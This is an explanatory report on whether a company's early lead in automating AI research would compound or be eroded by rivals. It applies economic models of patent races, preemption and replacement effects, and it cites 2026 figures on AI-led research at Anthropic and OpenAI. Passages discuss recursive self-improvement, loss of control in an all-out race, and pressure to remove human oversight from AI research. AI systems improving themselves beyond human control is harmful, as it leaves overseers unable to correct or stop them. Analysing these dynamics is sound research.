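# Would an early lead in automating AI research last? Evidence from technology races in chips and drugs

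## What is being asked, and how a lead is measured

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of improving AI, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to pursue. In 2026 the automation is partial. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all want to automate more of the work.

The idea goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems, describes a loop in which AI can take on more of the research as it improves, and the research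 produces better AI. The loop is called recursive self-improvement once no human has to step in at any point.

If one company gets ahead in automating AI research, its AI could speed up its research, the research could yield better AI, and the company might pull away for good. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that such an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Or rivals might copy the methods and catch up, as they often have in other industries. Which outcome a company expects affects how much money, computing power, staff and time it gives to making a system safe rather than more capable. A three-month safety test would use up a three-month lead, which matters more to a company that expects the lead to settle the contest than to one that expects rivals to catch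 up next year anyway.

Economists use "lock-in" for a lead that persists or grows through successive generations of a technology, and "leapfrogging" for when a trailing firm passes the leader, usually by getting to the next generation first. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first use by one firm or country and its use by others. One reason technology spreads is spillover, which happens when knowledge gained by one firm helps rivals who pay nothing for it. That knowledge can spread through published papers and employees who change jobs. AI companies take the risk of spillover seriously. When the independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research from the inside, Anthropic struck out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated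 aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing and debugging the code), running the experiments, and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, divides much the same work by job title. Research engineers write the code for experiments and keep it from crashing. Research scientists form hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power.

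AI was adopted mostly for the engineers' work. One workshop participant was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic was crediting its model Claude with 80% of the code it merged into its software. There is less evidence of AI helping with the scientists' work. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts.

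Anthropic has published the most detailed count for research as a whole. According to GovAI's summary, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and the division of computing power.

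A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records and chat messages from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded its automation from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone). The 26% is the work that AI led while people supervised. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was graded as at least a collaboration between people and AI.

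Claude grading Claude is an obvious weakness. Even if the grades are accurate, the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74% of the old time, which is about 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the other tasks can add to that speedup. According to Globaia's summary, METR put Anthropic's recent pace of improvement at roughly twice its earlier pace.

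OpenAI instead tracks research milestones and how long its agents run. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can take on a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In early September, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day of human work in the research organisation. By late November the figure was nearly six, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use is doubling roughly every month.

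Those numbers are impressive, but they measure inputs. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that running time counts neither discoveries nor better models. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI's success rates are less impressive and vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

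Even so, both companies are close to or past warning thresholds they set themselves. ai-monitor reports that OpenAI put a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its "High" category for AI self-improvement for the first time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

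People still direct AI research. At OpenAI, they set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Specialists disagree about how long this will last. A July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues reached no consensus on whether progress would speed up or level off, and some observers saw AI tools as a mundane step, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. The workshop took place before any of the figures above were available. But Salvaggio, who had several of them when writing in November 2026, still calls recursive self-improvement speculative and connects talk of an intelligence explosion with the investment boom.

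### Four things called a lead

"Ahead" can mean at least four things, and an argument about whether a lead lasts can go wrong because the two sides mean different things by it.

The time lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands today. The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at the same moment. It needs a unit, and test scores make a poor one, since a test tops out at 100%. A better unit is efficiency, in the sense of how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If the gap in efficiency is 2, the follower must use twice the computing power to get the same result. (It also means that a follower with twice the chips can draw level without having learned anything.)

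The pace of progress connects the two measures. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, and the follower is *m* months behind on the same path, then

$$\text{gap} = g^{\,m/12}$$

The same six-month lead produces a larger efficiency gap when progress is faster. If efficiency triples every year, the leader's system is about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's (the square root of 3). If efficiency grows ninefold a year, it is 3 times as efficient. Conversely, if the gap stays at 1.7 while the yearly pace rises from threefold to ninefold, the time lead shrinks from six months to three.

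If automated research speeds up the whole field, the capability gap can widen while the time lead stays the same, so measuring only the time lead would miss the change. The time lead matters to a company that wants a few spare months for safety tests, but the capability gap at a given moment seems more relevant to a government worried about one actor overpowering the rest.

Evaluators mostly measure time leads backwards, by asking how long ago the leader's systems performed as well as the follower's do now. AISI did this when it matched open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models released four to seven months earlier. At a steady pace, this backward measure equals the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If only the leader speeds up, the backward measure can be too low. For example, in a field where efficiency triples yearly, a leader six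 months ahead is 1.7 times as efficient as the follower. If the leader's efficiency starts growing ninefold a year, then six months later the leader is 3 times as efficient. The follower has by then reached the level the leader had when it sped up, so the backward measure still gives six months, but at its old pace the follower needs a full year to reach the leader's current level.

Market share is a company's portion of an industry's sales, and it can change a lot even if the same company still has the best system. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would catch up in roughly fourteen to eighteen months if it started with a quarter of its rival's sales. Price, sales staff and a well-timed product can all produce such growth.

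Profit is an even looser measure of a lead. A company can have the best system and the most customers but keep little of the value it creates, because competition pushes its prices down. Todd expects competition, much of it from open-source rivals, to make AI products sell for less than they are worth.

Sales and profits matter here mainly because they pay for the next round of research. They are also the easiest measures for historians of other industries to look up, so much of the evidence on technology races concerns market share, profit or launch dates. Evidence that leaders kept their profits does not by itself show that they kept their technical lead.

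### Why chips and drugs, and where the comparison strains

A single race shows very little about lock-in. The question is whether the winner of one round tends to win the next, so the evidence has to come from industries with many rounds. Disk drives, processors and memory chips each went through many generations in a few decades, often with several of the same firms competing. Drug companies race one another within a class of medicines, and then again in the next class. In all these industries research takes a large share of spending, as it does in AI, and the dates are well recorded. The trade press reported chip launches, patent offices date every application, and regulators record when they approve a drug.

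AI differs from chips and drugs in several ways, some of which make a lead more likely to last and others less. The first difference is patent protection. A firm that copies a patented drug can expect to lose in court until the patent runs out, whereas AI companies protect their training methods mostly by keeping them secret. Secrets leak, and a rival who works out the same method independently can usually use it. Drug leaders may therefore have kept their leads for reasons that don't apply to an AI leader.

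A chip maker's advantage also comes partly from its factories. The share of working chips rises with practice, so a rival that knows the design must still build a factory and learn to run it. AI also needs heavy equipment, in data centres, but much of it comes from common suppliers and can run one company's software as well as another's. A better algorithm doesn't require a new building, so both the leader and its copiers can move quickly from one generation to the next.

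Every drug company must test a medicine on patients for years before selling it, and these clinical trials give rivals a fair idea of how far along each company is. An AI company can use its own model without going through any such stage. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for internal research before releasing them to the public, and noted that faster progress could widen the gap between the systems inside a company and the ones outsiders can see. Release dates, the closest thing AI has to drug approval dates, may therefore understate a lead while it is growing.

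The last difference, which prompts this report's question, is that AI can take over the research that produces its successor. A drug does not discover the next drug, and although processors run the software used to design new ones, engineers still do the designing. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops of this kind. The easiest to picture is the software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and training techniques that produce better AI. By GovAI's estimate, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once. Disk drives and medicines can provide evidence on how rivals behave when they fall behind and how quickly knowledge spreads, but evidence on the strength of the software loop has to come from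 AI itself.

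## The case that an early lead compounds

The case for a lasting lead starts with the software loop, but the loop alone doesn't produce a permanent winner. Every company could have such a loop, and the followers could stay the same few months behind the leader indefinitely. The full argument needs five premises, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

### From better AI to a race with one runner

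For an early lead to compound, better AI has to be better at AI research, and there is growing evidence that it is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research made by human researchers and by Claude. Claude models from 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, beat them 64% of the time. A company can also use a better system almost immediately, whereas GovAI points out that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. GovAI estimates that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

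Each further step in automation also speeds up research more as full automation gets closer, because the remaining human work limits the overall pace, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly. A company that has automated 50% of the work then goes twice as fast as before, and one that has automated 55% goes 2.2 times as fast. At 90% and 95%, the speedups are tenfold and twentyfold. These figures are too high, because real AI takes time and experiments need computing power, but they show how two companies with nearly equal levels of automation could quickly separate as they approach full automation.

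The leader also has to benefit before anyone else does. Internal use is already extensive. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that automated research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", even though every frontier lab has made it a public goal.

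For the lead to compound, the leader must then put its gains into the next system before rivals can copy them. Here it helps to measure the diffusion lag in research cycles instead of months. If a rival needs six months to learn a method and the leader builds a new generation every six months, the copy arrives one generation late. If automation cuts the leader's cycle to two months, the same six-month lag means the copy arrives three generations late. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one cycle the "generation time" and argues that people who model intelligence explosions have neglected it. But the rival's own AI may also speed up the copying.

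Success also has to pay for more success. Better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys chips, and the chips train the next model and run more copies of the current one. Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. But they also note that AI companies' budgets come largely from outside investors, who pay for expected success more than for current sales. That weakens the premise, since a follower with a convincing plan can raise money too. (It could also strengthen it, if investors come to believe that leads compound and all back the leader.)

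A company's need for revenue also conflicts with its need for secrecy. It earns nothing directly from a model it keeps internal, but if it sells access, rivals can use the model for their own research or train on its answers. Even Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, calls it "non-obvious" in the online discussion *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* that self-improvement would secure the current leaders' position. Replies suggest that a company could keep its best model to itself and sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much outsiders can run. OpenAI already hides its reasoning models' full working so that competitors can't train on it.

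Finally, the argument requires that rivals give up or fall so far behind that their efforts no longer matter. Otherwise, a lead can last for years, but the leader is never free to slow down.

### Who makes the argument, and what they want

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts' views into three groups in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Supporters of one, the "dominance doctrine", believe that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time". They also believe that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would bring overwhelming military power, and that its owners could keep it under control.

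A fixed time lead gives the leader a growing advantage in efficiency only if progress keeps accelerating. At a steady pace, the ratio between the leader's efficiency and a rival's stays the same. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely even if the time lead didn't change.

Specialists disagree about whether progress will accelerate so sharply. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters gave an 18% chance of six years of AI progress happening in two in scenarios where AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The study came before the jump in automation during 2026, but in September of that year Cunningham and colleagues still calculated that the feedback, though getting stronger, was too weak to sustain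 an acceleration by itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, endorses racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his *Situational Awareness*, he writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He wants the United States to win, partly so that it has enough of a lead to slow down for safety at critical moments. Lawfare noted that he was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis.

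Anthropic has made this argument to investors and in public. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those two years are nearly over and several developers are still competing, though the prediction was about later cycles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued in an essay on export controls that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage". But in September 2026 he published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so a person can think leads compound without wanting everyone to go as fast as possible.

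Others make much the same argument as a warning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate that fully automated research, even if only ten times faster, would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think the first state to get there might gain a "strategic monopoly", and they expect that prospect to tempt governments. But they also think that in an all-out attempt "losing control is highly likely and the default", in which case the winner would gain little from its lead. Ord treats a winner-take-all race as one of several dangers that might justify speed limits, enforced pauses or bans on some kinds of self-improvement. Pistillo and colleagues worry that if companies believe an early lead could become permanent, they will have a strong reason not to keep people in charge of work that AI could do faster.

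Cunningham and colleagues list several possible effects of a self-sustaining acceleration, including the risk that small gaps in technical skill could grow into large gaps in capabilities and in power over the world. They ask the reader to imagine Anthropic or the US government with AI vastly better than anyone else's. They don't take a side on racing, and this risk is a conjecture rather than a result of their model, because their equations describe one developer or the whole economy and include no rivals who might copy, catch up or quit.

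### Why a firm might quit when it is barely behind

Companies with billions to spend don't usually give up because a rival is a month ahead, so the premise that followers stop competing can look like the weakest of the five. Economists worked out in the early 1980s when it would hold. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, imagined two firms after the same patent. Each firm pays a fixed monthly cost for research and gains experience, which raises its chance of making the discovery. With *w* months of experience, its expected profit for the next month is

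$$\mu(w)\,V - c$$

where *μ(w)* is the chance of success that month, *V* is the value of the patent and *c* is the monthly cost. If the patent is worth $100 million and research costs $2 million a month, then research loses money on average until the monthly chance of success reaches 2%.

Neither firm can work faster than the other, so the one that starts first always has more experience. The economists also assume that one firm alone could expect a profit, that two firms would expect a loss if both carried on to the end, and that a firm can't return once it stops.

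Under those conditions the second firm never starts, even if it would be only a day late. Suppose both firms carry on for a while. The leader eventually gains enough experience that it expects to profit from finishing the race even if its rival stays in, and from then on it will never quit. The follower, with a little less experience, hasn't reached that point. It expects to lose money if it continues against a rival that won't leave, so it quits. But the follower can foresee this at the start, and since it would lose money on average in the months before quitting, it does better to stay out. The leader can foresee this too, so it has no reason to leave early.

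Economists use the term ε-preemption for a race in which a tiny lead makes the follower drop out, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. Discovery depends partly on luck, so a firm that is a day behind has almost the same chance of winning as the leader. It still drops out because it can never become the favourite, and so can never make the leader quit.

The model supports the premise that rivals give up, and it does so without a feedback loop, since both firms learn at the same speed. But it assumes that the leader can be sure of staying ahead, which is what most of the AI argument is meant to prove. Nothing leaks from one firm to the other, and the follower can't catch up by buying twice as many chips. The model also assumes that the prize is too small for both firms to profit. If both could expect a profit after a long fight, neither would quit, and the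 investors who are still funding several AI companies at once may expect that outcome.

### When the follower can jump in front

Fudenberg and colleagues then changed the model in two ways, each of which can bring back competition. One change splits the race into a preliminary invention and a patentable design. The preliminary invention depends partly on luck, so a less experienced firm may get there first. Its chance of winning the patent then jumps above its rival's, possibly by enough to make the old leader quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower may still stay out from the start, compete up to a certain date, or keep going unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early.

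If progress in AI research depends on occasional new methods, a company that is behind at refining today's models might still be the first to find a method that makes them obsolete.

The other change was that each firm learns what its rival did in a period only after that period ends. In this version, discovery doesn't depend on luck. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps gets the patent, and in each period a firm can take one step or, for more than twice the cost, two. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance of winning.

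In a made-up example, the prize is worth 100, a walk costs 8 and a sprint costs 20, and the leader is one step from the finish while the follower is two steps away. If the leader walks and the follower sprints, they tie, and the follower comes out 30 ahead on average. If both sprint, the leader wins and the follower loses 20. If the follower always quit, the leader would save money by walking, but then the follower would do better to sprint, so both sides have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 60% of the time and otherwise walks, while the follower quits 76% of the time and otherwise sprints. The follower's expected profit is then zero, and it can't do better by changing its strategy.

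A follower two steps behind always drops out, however big the prize. A bigger prize does let a follower one step behind keep competing from further away from the finish. The shorter the delay in seeing a rival's work, the closer the follower has to be to the leader for the race to be worthwhile, and with no delay, any lead is enough to make the follower drop out.

The argument that an AI lead compounds relies on companies working in secret, but in this model secrecy keeps the follower in the race. If the leader could watch its rival's research as it happened, it could speed up whenever the rival did, and the rival would have no reason to try. Secrecy may therefore protect the leader's methods while also preventing it from seeing that a rival is about to overtake it.

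A rival could also take the lead by theft. Aschenbrenner concedes that, with security at American labs as it was in 2024, China could steal the key algorithms or even a finished automated researcher. It could then start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking less care, reach superintelligence first. He also notes that Google looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. If he is right on both counts, a lead of a few months is decisive only for a company or country that can guard its secrets.

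### Races with several stages

A lead can grow even if followers stay in the race, because they may put in less effort. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied how hard two competitors try as rivalry and luck change the gap between them. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. The leader has more to gain from winning the next stage because its rival may then be too discouraged to try hard, while a follower that wins it only draws level and faces an expensive contest. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version of the Harris and Vickers model in which one player can be stronger than the other, also produces this discouragement effect.

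These models support the premise that rivals fall away, even when the leader isn't certain of staying ahead. The leader tries harder, becomes more likely to win the next stage, and then faces an even less determined rival. But the models don't show that the leader's AI makes its research more productive. If it does, the two effects could add up, since the leader would put in more effort and get more from each unit of it.

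There is some laboratory evidence for this behaviour. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people at random in patent-race games and found that average effort was highest when the two players were tied. This fits the prediction about close races, though a game between anonymous players is very different from a contest between companies with thousands of staff.

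The two sides may also value the prize differently. In an earlier model, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends partly on how much each side values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. A government that thinks its survival is at stake would therefore be harder to discourage than a firm that wants a profit. Trying to win by convincing rivals that the lead will be permanent could backfire. Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind could mean being "permanently left behind", and a rival that believes him has more to lose by quitting. If it also sees a way to jump ahead, it may race harder.

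All these races end when somebody wins the patent, whereas the compounding argument is about a lead that carries over from one generation of AI to the next. Treating each generation as a stage would stretch the models to cover this, but then something, perhaps superintelligence, has to serve as the finish line. If AI turns out to be a long series of products with no final prize, a lot depends on whether the current leader has more reason than a newcomer to pay for the next breakthrough, and these models do not settle that.

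## The case that an early lead erodes

A company that discovers a better way to train AI pays for the experiments that failed as well as the one that worked. A rival that learns what worked can skip most of the failures. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved helps, because a rival can then search for a solution with more confidence.

Suppose the leader needs six months to make each advance and a follower needs four months to copy it. A follower that starts a year behind gains two months with every advance until it is four months behind. The gap then stays at four months, because the follower can't start copying a method that the leader hasn't found yet. Fast copying therefore limits the leader's time lead, but the follower needs discoveries of its own to catch up or go ahead. The limit also depends on the leader's speed. If automated research cut the leader's six months to three, and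 copying still took four, the follower would lose a month with every advance.

AI companies have few ways to stop the copying. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of economic research on competition and innovation, notes that patents give inventors little protection in many industries. AI companies depend mostly on secrecy, which has limits. A researcher who changes jobs can leave every file behind and still remember which ideas failed. A chip supplier that solves a problem for one customer can offer the solution to the next. Rivals can also train their models on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation.

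Discovery may also get harder as a field advances, and the leader reaches the hard problems first. Suppose the first doubling of AI efficiency takes four months of work, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. Two companies spend the same amount, but one started six months earlier. When the leader completes its second doubling, after ten months, its system is twice as efficient as the follower's. When it completes its fourth, after about 32 months, its system is only about 1.4 times as efficient. The capability gap has shrunk, although the time lead is still six months. If the follower can also copy the leader's work, both the gap and the time lead shrink.

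A follower has no reason to pay for developing the leader's technology if competition between the two would eliminate all the profit. Gilbert points out that the first inventor could then have the market to itself even without a patent. AI companies seem to avoid this problem because their products differ. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in heavy demand in early 2025 even though it cost more than twice as much as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same amount of input text and scored 60% on a coding test where Gemini scored 73%. A company without the top score can evidently still find paying customers, and that revenue helps it keep competing.

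### Why the leader may have less reason to hurry

The other half of the case is that the leader has a weaker incentive to look for the next breakthrough. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it would earn with an invention and without it. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist already profits from its old technology, so it gains only the increase in profit from a better one. A newcomer has no such profits to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect.

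Suppose a monopolist earns 10 units a year, and a modest invention would raise that to 16. If a newcomer got the invention instead, it would compete with the monopolist's old product and earn 7, while the old monopolist would earn 5.

In Arrow's model, the monopolist faces no threat from newcomers. The invention would raise its profit from 10 to 16, a gain of 6, while a newcomer would value the invention at 7.

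In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the monopolist is safe from new competitors. In their model, both firms can spend money to win the patent, and the one that spends more always gets it, as in an auction. The monopolist would earn 16 if it won and 5 if it lost, so it will bid up to 11. The newcomer still won't bid more than 7. The monopolist can outbid it because one firm with the whole market earns 16, while two competing firms earn only 12 between them. This is a form of preemption, in which a leader invests enough, and early enough, to make its rivals stop competing.

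A year later Jennifer Reinganum came to the opposite conclusion. In her model, research spending raises a firm's chance of success but doesn't guarantee it, and nobody knows when the discovery will come. She considered a drastic invention, one so good that the old technology no longer limits what the winner can earn. Suppose the winner gets 16 and the loser nothing, and the monopolist keeps earning its 10 until somebody succeeds. Success would add 6 to the monopolist's profit and 16 to the newcomer's, so the newcomer invests more.

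The monopolist could lose everything here. If the newcomer were certain to succeed tomorrow, the monopolist would have no profits left to protect and would want the invention as badly as the newcomer does. But as long as the newcomer might fail, the monopolist earns another month of profit for every month without a discovery.

| Situation | Gain to the incumbent | Gain to the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
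| Modest invention, incumbent safe from entry | 16 − 10 = 6 | 7 |
| Modest invention, highest spender sure to win | 16 − 5 = 11 | 7 |
| Drastic invention, highest spender sure to win | 16 − 0 = 16 | 16 |
| Drastic invention, uncertain date | 16 − 10 = 6 above current profit | 16 |

The two famous results differ in two assumptions, and changing only one doesn't reliably reverse the outcome. The incumbent and the newcomer value a drastic invention equally if the highest spender is sure to win. If the invention is modest and its date is uncertain, either firm may invest more. Gilbert found it easy to construct plausible examples in which the incumbent spends at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

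In 1985 Reinganum extended her model to a series of drastic inventions, with each winner becoming the next incumbent. In every round the incumbent invests less than each challenger, so it is the least likely to win. This is about the purest version of the case for erosion, and Josh Lerner later used disk drive makers to test the idea that trailing firms innovate more. But as Fudenberg and colleagues point out, past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of success in models like Reinganum's, so no firm can ever pull ahead. These models therefore exclude by assumption the cumulative advantage that worries people about AI.

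### Auction or lottery?

In AI development, training a larger system by known methods is fairly predictable, so the company that spends most has a good chance of getting the best result. The search for a new method is less certain, and closer to the race in Reinganum's model. Gilbert and Newbery's argument may therefore apply better in years when progress comes mainly from scale, and Reinganum's when it comes from new ideas.

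Most new AI models have not been what economists call drastic inventions, which make competing products obsolete. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released earlier that month, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, also gained users quickly without an obvious drop in the use of other models. The data cover three months on one marketplace, mostly coding and role-play apps, and leave out people using ChatGPT directly. A system that could take over all AI research might be drastic, because it could make every other company's products obsolete.

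Modest inventions and predictable returns seem to favour the leader, but Gilbert and Newbery's result also assumes that the monopolist faces no competition in its existing product, that a patent keeps everyone else out, and that there is no other way into the market. None of these conditions holds in AI. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, added that the result holds only if firms cannot trade the patent afterwards. If they can, an entrant that is better at research always wins, because it can sell the patent to the monopolist, which will pay well to avoid a competitor. A talented AI start-up that expects a larger company to buy it has a similar reason to stay in the race.

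Gilbert describes two studies of markets where several firms already compete, as in AI. John Vickers found that when many similar firms share a market, a newcomer has more to gain from a small cost saving than any of them does. Jan Boone looked at firms that start with different costs and found that the least efficient one values a new process most when competition is weak, which helps it catch up. When competition is fierce, the most efficient firm values it most and tends to stay in front.

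Competition in AI looks fierce. In the 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. By Boone's reasoning, such competition should favour the leader. Yet they also find frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers. This turnover is in usage, which can shift without any change in who has the best technology, but it is hard to reconcile with a market where the leader reliably outbids everyone. It may not last, though. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the AI industry's structure, also finds fierce competition, but it identifies economies of scale that could later leave fewer companies in the market.

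### Do AI companies have old profits to protect?

The replacement effect depends on how much longer the old product would have made money. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, modeled this for patents with a fixed end date. Just after an invention, the leader has years of profit ahead and little reason to replace its own product. As the patent runs out, the leader has less profit to lose and spends more on research.

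An AI model has no such end date, but rivals' next releases have much the same effect. Suppose a model earns a profit of 10 a month and would keep its customers for two years. A company that replaces it today puts up to 240 of profit at risk, but only 30 if rivals will overtake the model in three months anyway. When models are overtaken that quickly, a leader should have nearly as much incentive as a challenger to develop the next one, so there is much less reason to expect the leader to slow down.

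AI companies' new models do displace sales of their older ones. As Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught on, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, which is what Fradkin would expect if the new model's customers came mainly from Anthropic itself. This doesn't show whether the replacement effect held Anthropic back. Releasing the new model doesn't rule the effect out, because the theory predicts only that an incumbent will put less effort into innovation. Customer loyalty could make the effect larger by keeping old models in use longer. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025 version) found that although more firms were using several models, most still did the bulk of their work with one.

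A company can also keep selling its old model beside the new one, and most AI companies do. Arrow's argument was about cheaper ways to make the same product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his ranking can reverse for new products, because a monopolist that sells both products can set their prices together, while a newcomer must compete with the old one. In the paper's economic model, the monopolist has the stronger incentive whenever the new product is better. That fits AI companies fairly well when they sell a cheap older model for simple tasks and an expensive new one for hard tasks.

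The classic replacement effect probably applies most to a company with a large existing business that AI could undermine, such as Google with its search advertising. The effect looks weak for automated research itself, because an AI system that runs experiments inside a company takes no sales from the company's products. But the system uses computing power that could have served paying customers, and a leader with more customers may have to give up more revenue to run it.

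### Leaders who coast and leaders who commit

A leader could also slow down because of the knowledge it has built up, regardless of its old profits. Ulrich Doraszelski (2003) changed the standard patent race so that a firm's chance of success depends on everything it has learned as well as what it spends now. Gilbert explains that a leader in this model can "rest on its laurels", because its stock of knowledge may produce the discovery even if it cuts its research budget. The follower has no such stock, so it spends more and closes the gap.

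Whether an early lead erodes depends on how much each extra unit of knowledge helps. If each unit helps less than the one before, the follower always invests more than the leader. If each unit helps more, the leader has good reason to keep adding to its knowledge, though a follower may still push to catch up once it has learned enough. The argument for a lasting AI lead amounts to a claim that automated research is the second case, since better AI makes the next piece of research more productive.

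A leader might also commit to heavy spending before its rivals decide what to do. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* shows that this can eliminate the replacement effect, provided anyone can enter the race. If the leader holds back, new firms enter until entry is no longer profitable, and the leader's old product becomes obsolete just as soon as if it had invested. Since going slowly can't prolong the old product's life, the leader has no reason to hold back, and it invests more than any entrant.

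With a fixed number of competitors, the result reverses. The leader can commit to doing little research, which encourages the others to do less too, so everyone's current profits last longer. Etro draws the odd conclusion that constant leapfrogging is a sign of barriers to entry, and that a lasting leader may be a sign of open competition.

AI doesn't fit either version neatly. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, which resembles a race with a fixed set of competitors. But those companies sign large data centre contracts years in advance, and if these are strategic commitments at all, they look more like attempts to stay ahead than attempts to make the race less intense.

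### Close rivals and distant ones

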